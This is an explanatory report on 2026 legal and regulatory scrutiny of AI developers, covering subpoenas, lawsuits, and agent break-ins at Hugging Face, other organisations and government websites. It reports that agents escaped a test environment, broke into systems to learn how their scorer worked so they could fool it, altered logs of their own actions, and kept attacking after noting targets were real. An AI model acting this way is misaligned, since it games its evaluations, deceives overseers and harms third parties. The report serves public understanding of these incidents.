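# Calls to investigate frontier AI developers: the legal and regulatory proposals, and the earlier scrutiny of technology firms

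## Who can investigate an AI developer, and what an investigation is

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. This report mostly concerns five American firms: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by chief executive Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is led by chief executive Dario Amodei; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. These companies now also build AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out many-step tasks on their own.

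In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking how it handled personal data and developed its models, according to The Indian Express. Calls for scrutiny multiplied after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Separately, families and state officials had been alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged users to harm themselves or other people. Legislators, regulators, state law officers and private plaintiffs have responded with letters, subpoenas, hearings and lawsuits, and journalists tend to call nearly all of these "investigations".

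### What counts as an investigation

An investigation is fact-finding by a body with some official standing. It is neither a charge nor a finding of wrongdoing. California's dealings with OpenAI show how an investigation differs from a lawsuit. A state attorney general is the state's chief law officer and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 1 October he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office was still gathering facts at that stage. On 16 November he sued, which put the matter before a judge.

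In a lawsuit, anyone with a legal claim can ask a court to decide a dispute. In an enforcement action, a public authority seeks a penalty or an order against a company it accuses of breaking the law. Bonta's suit is both. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) also sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, on 29 September, but LASST is a private group, so its suit is not an enforcement action. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group wants no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission.

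Press reports use these terms loosely. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* described the FTC's current inquiry as an "enforcement action" when the agency had not publicly accused anyone. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said the FTC might compel the two companies to testify before Congress, which appears to be a mistake, because the FTC takes testimony itself and Congress issues its own subpoenas.

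At a legislative hearing, members of a committee question witnesses, usually in public, to inform new laws or put pressure on a company. They cannot convict anyone, and they often do not compel witnesses to attend. Senator Josh Hawley, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee, said Altman had declined an invitation to its 30 September hearing on "rogue AI". Earlier that month, Hawley had opened his own inquiry into the break-in, as Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

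A voluntary outside review has even less force, because the evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show it. METR, a research group that tests AI models, is one such third-party evaluator. Evaluators can also come under scrutiny themselves. According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, the FTC was likely to examine METR as part of its inquiry.

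New regulation also differs from an investigation. It sets rules for future conduct, while an investigation examines what happened and, often, whether it broke existing rules. Many officials want both. Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress in September asking it to regulate large AI developers. President Trump has preferred to rely on existing law enforcement and on the companies themselves. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the voluntary accord that the heads of all five companies signed with him that month, which provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord does not give subpoena power to the auditors a company hires under it.

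### Six kinds of investigator

Investigators differ mainly in whether they can compel evidence, whether they can punish a company or order it to change, and whether they publish what they find.

Before any lawsuit, the FTC investigates mainly through civil investigative demands, which are subpoena-like orders for documents and testimony. It uses them to look for unfair or deceptive practices, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. It often settles by consent order, a binding agreement that carries penalties if breached. Private plaintiffs cannot compel such evidence until they sue and their case reaches discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and give sworn testimony.

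Accident investigators try to establish why a failure happened, and leave it to others to decide who is to blame or must pay. An American example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Its remit is transport, so the table below includes it as a model for AI, though it currently has no such power over AI developers. Specialist regulators enforce laws written for a particular industry. The European Commission has this role under the European Union's AI Act, and Bloomberg puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's yearly sales.

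| Investigator | Can it compel evidence? | Can it punish or order changes? | Does it publish what it finds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer agency (FTC) | Yes, by civil investigative demand | Yes, by consent order, its own proceedings or a lawsuit | Rarely during an inquiry; complaints and settlements are normally public |
| State law officers (attorneys general) | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court or a settlement | Mainly in the complaint, if they sue |
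| Private plaintiffs | Only after suing, through discovery | Through a court, which can award damages or issue orders | They need not; some evidence emerges in filings and at trial |
| Legislatures | Yes, if a committee uses its subpoena power; letters and invitations have no such force | No, though they can change the law | Usually, in hearings and reports |
| Accident investigators | Yes, where the law gives them that power | No; they make recommendations | Yes, that is the purpose |
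| Specialist regulators (European Commission) | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes, including fines | Little at the early stages |

A "yes" in the first column doesn't guarantee that a company will hand over everything an investigator demands. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. An investigator who thinks a company is withholding material has to ask a court to enforce the demand or, as Bonta did, sue using the evidence the office already has.

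In Congress, the majority party largely controls the subpoena power. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on two letters from August 2026 in which 51 House Democrats asked the companies to explain how their agents had escaped. Democrats were then in the minority, so the companies could have ignored the letters without legal consequence. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the party takes control of both chambers, and with them the subpoena power, on 3 January 2027.

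The second and third columns show a trade-off between the power to punish and public disclosure. The FTC can obtain orders against a company, but its inquiry is confidential, and most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials and terse confirmations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, cannot fine anyone, but it published a 61-page report on its covert tests of whether four AI platforms would help plan a terrorist attack. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* describes the report. Someone who mainly wants to learn what went wrong inside a developer may get more from an investigator with no power to punish, while someone who wants the developer to pay or stop needs an investigator with enforcement powers.

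### How certain is a claim?

Statements about AI developers vary widely in how well they are proven. The basis for a statement may be, from weakest to strongest, an allegation, a company admission, an outside review, a settlement without admission, or a court finding. This order is rough, because a settlement can establish less about the facts than a careful review does, though it binds the company more.

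Allegations rank lowest. Even a detailed, well-sourced complaint is one side's account. Bonta's complaint rests on "information and belief", a legal phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes to be true but has yet to prove. His claims that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety are allegations of this kind.

A company's admission is stronger evidence, since firms seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves. OpenAI has said publicly that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so there is little reason to doubt that the break-in happened. But the company chooses what to disclose, and it can admit an event without admitting that it broke the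 law. OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the LASST suit "completely without merit", and those positions are consistent.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number now circulates widely, but the public has the admission only secondhand, through the complaint filed by the company's opponent in court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. When Bonta calls Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", a listener could easily picture 80 break-ins of the same size, which no public evidence so far supports.

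An outside review is a check by someone other than the company or its accuser, and its value depends on the reviewer's access and methods. GAO's investigators ran their own tests and found that each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. They also wrote that the details were not novel and that many were available online, and plaintiffs' complaints tend to omit qualifications of this kind. The tests date from spring 2026, and the companies told GAO that they were still refining their platforms. The report is good evidence of how those products behaved at the time, but it does not establish whether any company broke the law.

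In a settlement, the company agrees to pay or change its conduct, commonly without admitting wrongdoing, and the case ends before a court has ruled on every issue. A large payment suggests that the company thought a trial would be risky or expensive, but it does not show which allegations were true. This matters for AI because the state suits against OpenAI borrow heavily from claims that Meta settled in August.

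The highest level is a court's finding on the merits, which a higher court can still overturn. The California case has no such finding, and many rulings before that stage decide other questions. In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. That ruling decided which court should hear the case and left open whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. A company's motion to dismiss also comes before any finding of fact. OpenAI has moved to dismiss claims by victims' families and survivors who blame its chatbot for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise those claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

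### What "under investigation" tells you

The fact that a company is under investigation is very little evidence of guilt. In January 2024, the FTC sent compulsory orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, asking about the big firms' investments in the two AI start-ups. O'Brien (2024) reported this under the headline *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, and in ordinary speech all five companies were under investigation. But the FTC sent the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to require companies to report on their practices for a study, without accusing them of anything. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes the exercise as a study of how such partnerships could affect competition.

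The word "investigation" also covers far more serious matters. Florida's attorney general widened his investigation of OpenAI to include possible criminal charges before he filed a civil suit, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. It is therefore useful to ask which law the investigator has in mind and whether anyone has made an accusation yet. The FTC's current inquiry concerns consumer-protection law, and the agency has not said whether it has found a violation.

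Whether a developer is investigated also depends partly on what it has disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic attract most of the attention over agents, and both had published accounts of their own incidents. OpenAI complains that California singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. That argument is self-interested, but it is a reason not to treat a rival's absence from the list below as a clean record.

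### Main actions open in early December 2026

The dates are those on which each action began or became public.

- January 2026: California opened an investigation into sexual images made without consent using xAI's Grok (California Attorney General).
- 1 June: Florida sued OpenAI and Altman; in September it sought a temporary injunction against the company (Rohrer).
- Summer: Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, as Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reported.
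- September: Senator Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI (Solender and Curi).
- September: British Columbia sued OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).
- 29 September: LASST sued OpenAI in a California court (Liu).
- 30 September: the FTC confirmed its inquiry; on 14 October it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News).
- 1 October: Reuters reported that 15 states, led by Iowa, were seeking information from OpenAI about Hugging Face (Reuters).
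- October: the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information; formal proceedings may follow in December or January (Bloomberg).
- 14 October: eight states sued OpenAI separately over ChatGPT, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, set out.
- 16 November: California sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing (IBTimes UK).
- 25 November: Law360 reported OpenAI's request that a federal court dismiss the Florida State University suits (Mathur-Ashton).

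## The harms cited: break-ins by AI agents and injuries to chatbot users

The actions just listed are based on two very different kinds of harm. In the first, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, or misused websites that were open to them. Developers have admitted most of these incidents, so the arguments are about how serious they were, how early the developer could have known and how long it took to tell anyone. In the second, people who used chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, killed themselves, hurt others, developed delusions or followed bad medical advice. It is usually clear that someone was harmed, so the argument is about whether the chatbot was the cause.

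### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of the agent incidents because the victim, the developer and two outside research groups have published accounts of it.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an intruder had entered the live systems that run its service and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It had not yet worked out whether the intruder had touched customers' or partners' data, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose agents they were.

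OpenAI also did not know at first that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, sets out the timeline from OpenAI's 37-page post-mortem. The agents had left the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

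OpenAI (2026) said in that first public statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This fits the alarm of 19 July, though Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI's concession gives some support to Bonta's allegation that the attack was foreseeable, but doesn't prove it, since a signal that looks obvious in August may have been one of a great many in June.

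OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour, though only for the week of 7 to 13 July. They read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' step-by-step reasoning, and found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the answers to their test, but according to METR and Redwood, the agents already had a way to produce an answer for any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some of them also altered the logs of their own actions. OpenAI's first account was candid about the event but wrong about the motive. Accounts of the incidents below could contain similar errors, since nearly all the information comes from the developer.

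In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had also accessed four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the same incident. They used two of those accounts to support the operation and only read data in the other two. OpenAI said that it had found nothing else of comparable severity. Reuters reported on 10 September, in an article carried by CNA, that the company's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication.

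### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found break-ins at three organisations. In each test, Claude had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network and was told it had no internet access. The test environment was in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) was corrected to reflect Anthropic's account that the models did not "escape".

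In the case Anthropic considers most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

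The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recorded in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic takes some comfort in its newest model having behaved best, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

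All of this comes from Anthropic's own admissions. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and the company has not named any of the three. A month later, an outside review by METR was still only planned. The list was also incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic found this case only in August, after a much larger search.

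All four cases happened in tests built by the same contractor, and The Next Web blames the supply chain for safety tests. That is probably partly right, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had similar trouble in its own work. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reports that in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of those runs used Mythos 5, and the rest used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst of them, an agent created several fake identities to win approval for inserting malicious code into a public software project.

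### Meta, Google and government websites

There is much less evidence about Meta and Google. The Next Web mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and CNA reports that Meta disclosed a breach by its own agents before 10 September. Neither outlet names the company or describes what the model accessed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* includes Google among the developers whose agents have been involved in a series of successful and failed break-ins. This does not establish that a Google agent got into anything, and the report needs confirming.

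The Australian case is firmer, because a government has spoken about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that in June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language report that draws on the Associated Press. The agent got around the portal's access restrictions without permission. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September. The company says it has found no sign that the agent accessed patient records, but so far it is the only source for that claim.

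OpenAI's agents also misbehaved on American government websites over the summer, though the consequences appear slight. One used login details it had found online to get data from the Census Bureau. Others copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and shared it on an online forum. OpenAI confirmed both incidents but denied that either was a breach. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that the company accepted the agent should not have used the Census credentials. The Census incident looks like at least a borderline break-in, in the ordinary sense of entering a system without the owner's permission, even though the data was public.

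The Commerce Department, which runs the Census Bureau, said the data was public and contained nothing private. The SEC said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information.

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, found further cases without relying on any developer's cooperation, using a Portuguese web archive and a public website-scanning service. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports crude, failed hacking attempts against a US Education Department site and against Library and Archives Canada. It also reports that agents probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states, sometimes in breach of the sites' usage policies. The researchers found no case in this data of an agent obtaining information that was not already public.

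The evidence does not support attributing all of the incidents to OpenAI. Gulf News notes that Transluce could not show that the company's agents were behind those involving the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI was still investigating the attempt on the Education Department, which said its own checks had found no effect on its website or databases.

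Anthropic described similar incidents in a report of 9 October, which Ghaffary covers in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The company said Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms that it should not have and got around restrictions on public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

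One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that Claude had instructions never to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip and no investigator ever saw it. The police confirmed this and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems. The incident was therefore not a break-in and did no practical damage, but a slightly more convincing tip could have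 wasted detectives' time or pointed them at an innocent person.

### How long the developers took

| Incident (2026) | Happened | Developer found it | Told those affected | Became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, from the victim | Forlini |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
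| Fourth case (Anthropic) | January | August | Undated | 9 September | The Next Web |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | During its review after Hugging Face | 10 September | September | The Insider |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | During the same review | In the weeks before publication | Late September | Hindustan Times |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The Pulse of NH |

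Philadelphia's police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover what its model had done and another nine to tell the police. Wherever both dates are available, most of the delay came before the developer knew. The Next Web points out that a legal duty to report an incident starts only when the company learns of it, so a strict notification rule would have done little for Philadelphia, and better monitoring would have helped more.

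The Medicare case could be an exception. OpenAI notified Australia about three months after the event, and an investigator would want to know how long its staff had known about the entry by then. Altman has conceded that the company did not disclose some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was prioritising them by severity. On 9 October the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary.

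Victims do not reliably detect break-ins either. Hugging Face, itself an AI company, caught its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had missed theirs. The number of known incidents so far depends heavily on how thoroughly each developer has searched its own logs, and is almost certainly lower than the true number.

### What the complaints allege about users

The main public record of harms to users is in lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix read the 13 complaints that eight states and several private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. The physical harms described in the complaints include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of paranoia and delusions. The complaints also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking.

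The states variously accuse ChatGPT of promoting suicide and violence, assisting with them, or failing to discourage them. A transcript can show that a chatbot urged someone to act, but the claim that it failed to discourage them depends on what a better response would have been and whether it would have worked.

The states also offer an explanation for these harms. They argue that OpenAI used sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged and dependent. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona's complaint adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities. The explanation is plausible, because a chatbot that agrees with everything would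 be bad for someone who is becoming delusional, but at this stage it is an unproven allegation.

In cases of violence, the relevance of chat logs depends on the claim they are used to support. Some victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University blame ChatGPT for the attack. *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*, a machine-written Particle.news digest and so only a lead, reports that Tampa prosecutors say a double-murder suspect asked ChatGPT about hiding a body. If they are right, the chat is evidence against the suspect, but a question about disposing of a body doesn't suggest that the chatbot caused a killing. The digest also says that OpenAI staff urged the company to alert police to violent conversations, which raises a third kind of claim, about a failure to warn.

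The allegations about children's data are easier to test than any of these. The states say that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks, and a mother and her two children have brought a proposed class action over the same practice. These claims don't require proof that a child was injured, and a regulator can demand the company records that show whether OpenAI checked ages and obtained consent.

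OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all predate it. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended, but its review does not show that anyone was harmed as a result.

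### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had around 800 million weekly users, so the percentages came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its numbers might change as its methods improved.

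These figures measure how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, though people often quote them as a measure of harm. Some of those users may be worse off for it, and others may have had nobody else to talk to at the time. The figures do show that OpenAI knows it is dealing with vulnerable people on a very large scale, so it is reasonable to investigate the quality of ChatGPT's answers to them.

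### Why counting deaths proves little

Suppose that ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, a rate of roughly 9 per 100,000. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at that rate and the product has no effect on them at all, the expected number of deaths is

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year,

or about 2,000 a week. And a weekly user is by definition somebody who has used the product in the past seven days. Most of these people would therefore leave behind a recent chat history, and many would probably have written about how they felt. A lawyer looking for suicides that closely followed conversations with ChatGPT could find thousands of them every year in a world where ChatGPT was harmless. A complaint that lists several deaths, or several dozen, cannot by that count alone show that the product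 is dangerous.

The calculation is crude. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, sex, wealth and country, and suicide rates vary greatly with each of these. The American rate is about 14 per 100,000, which would raise the expected figure to 168,000. Many countries also under-record suicides, and the 1.2 billion weekly users are not the same people every week.

More importantly, the calculation does not show that ChatGPT is harmless, because it assumes that ChatGPT has no effect on suicide. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 5%, it would cause about 5,400 additional deaths a year, but nobody could see them in the total because the uncertainty about the baseline is more than ten times as large. A reduction of 5,400 deaths would be just as hard to see. Nor would the 108,000 other deaths be a defence in an individual case where a transcript shows a chatbot urging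 a particular person towards suicide.

### What better evidence looks like

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They quoted exchanges in which, they allege, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that the full history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. Both descriptions could be accurate. Each side has picked the passages that help it, so a court or an investigator would need the complete transcripts. Even those would not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

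The timing of symptoms helps a little in judging whether a chatbot caused them. The case for causation is stronger if someone's delusions began after months of heavy use and took their content from the chats than if a doctor had diagnosed psychosis the year before. But timing can also mislead, because the illness may have caused the heavy use. A person entering a manic episode may sleep two hours a night and spend the rest of it typing.

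Randomised trials are the cleanest way to get comparison groups for testing whether chatbots harm users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, describes a trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, and they socialised less. Critics quote this finding, but the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may chat more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with not using one.

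Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave about 105 of their 210 adult participants access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the others on a waiting list for comparison. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further in the chatbot group. So a chatbot can help people in distress, at least when clinicians have designed it for that purpose and researchers are watching for emergencies. ChatGPT is a general product without that supervision, so the result may not apply to it.

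Neither trial can show whether chatbots contribute to suicide, which is the question the lawsuits raise. Suicide is too rare for a study of a few hundred people over a few weeks to detect a change in its rate, and no ethics board would let researchers assign people at risk to a chatbot they suspected of encouraging self-harm. A natural experiment is more promising. OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers in August 2026, changing the product for one age group at a known date. Researchers could compare crisis conversations or hospital visits among teenagers before and after the change, using adults to account for other changes over the same period. They would need OpenAI's usage data to do this well.

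The evidence therefore makes it credible that chatbots harmed some individual users, and a complete transcript could make the claim very credible in a given case. Chatbots might also affect rates of suicide or psychosis across all users, but the evidence here neither demonstrates such an effect nor rules it out.

### Feared catastrophes

Advocates of investigation also cite harms that have not happened. Idaho claims in its complaint, quoted by Fortune, that the public has already suffered irreparable harm that includes "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The collapse is a prediction, though the same sentence also lists lost relatives and cyberattacks, which are claims about the past that a court can test.

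The starkest prediction is that AI could wipe out all humans within a decade. CNA attributes it to two researchers whose warnings went viral in September 2026, and who also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were developing AI recklessly. Forlini raises a nearer possibility, that the next agents to escape might attack a bank or a hospital.

According to a report by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic put lighter safeguards on its earlier models, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known bioweapons. For its current models, the company said "the evidence is no longer certain", and it has restricted access to a wide range of biological research queries. Anthropic is admitting that it can no longer rule out its models giving dangerous help with biological weapons, but it has not said that anyone has received such help.

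The break-ins make some of these forecasts more credible than they were a year ago. Agents got out of a test environment, coordinated by the hundreds and tampered with records of their actions, and OpenAI did not notice for a week. But they did this to get a good score on a test. In its first three cases, Anthropic likewise reported no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. Predicting extinction from these incidents requires assuming that far more capable systems will cause far greater damage and that developers' controls will not keep up. Those assumptions may be right, but an investigation of what happened in July can test only the one about controls.

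## The argument for official investigation and the objections to it

Most people who want an official investigation of AI developers rely on some version of the same argument, which has five premises:

1. The harms are serious.
2. The decisive evidence about them is inside the companies.
3. What the companies release voluntarily is incomplete or selected.
4. Only compulsory process, such as a subpoena, can fill the gap.
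5. The gain from an investigation outweighs its cost.

A person can accept the first three and still oppose an investigation, and most of the serious disagreement is about the last two.

### How serious the harms are

Some of the strongest warnings come from the developers' former employees. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that people should demand that "our governments protect us from the catastrophe of out-of-control AI", according to Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026).

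The obvious objection is that the agent break-ins have done very little damage so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he also argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition could have been catastrophic, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

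That is a forecast rather than a finding, but an investigation would be justified even if it turned out to be wrong. When a failure has hurt nobody, people can learn from it without anyone having been harmed, and a modest chance that the next one will be much worse is enough reason to find out how this one happened. In the chatbot cases, an investigation could help settle the dispute about causation.

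### Where the evidence is

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate on 16 September with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations. They said that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the unreleased models can do or whether companies follow their own safety commitments.

This is somewhat overstated, because outsiders can learn a lot about what an AI system did. Hugging Face caught its intruder without OpenAI's help, Transluce traced agents across government websites using public archives, and GAO tested chatbots by using them.

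Outsiders have much more trouble learning what the company knew. Transluce could not always tell whose agents it was looking at, and no web archive records which alarms OpenAI's staff saw in June or who decided to carry on testing. In the chatbot cases, a family may have every message its child exchanged with ChatGPT and still not know whether the company had tested how the model responds to suicidal teenagers. The facts that separate bad luck from negligence are in internal messages, test results and the memories of employees.

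### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has argued that the access OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack was not enough. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "six days of supervised access is not public release", Mother Jones reported. House members had also asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI supplied some of them on 31 August.

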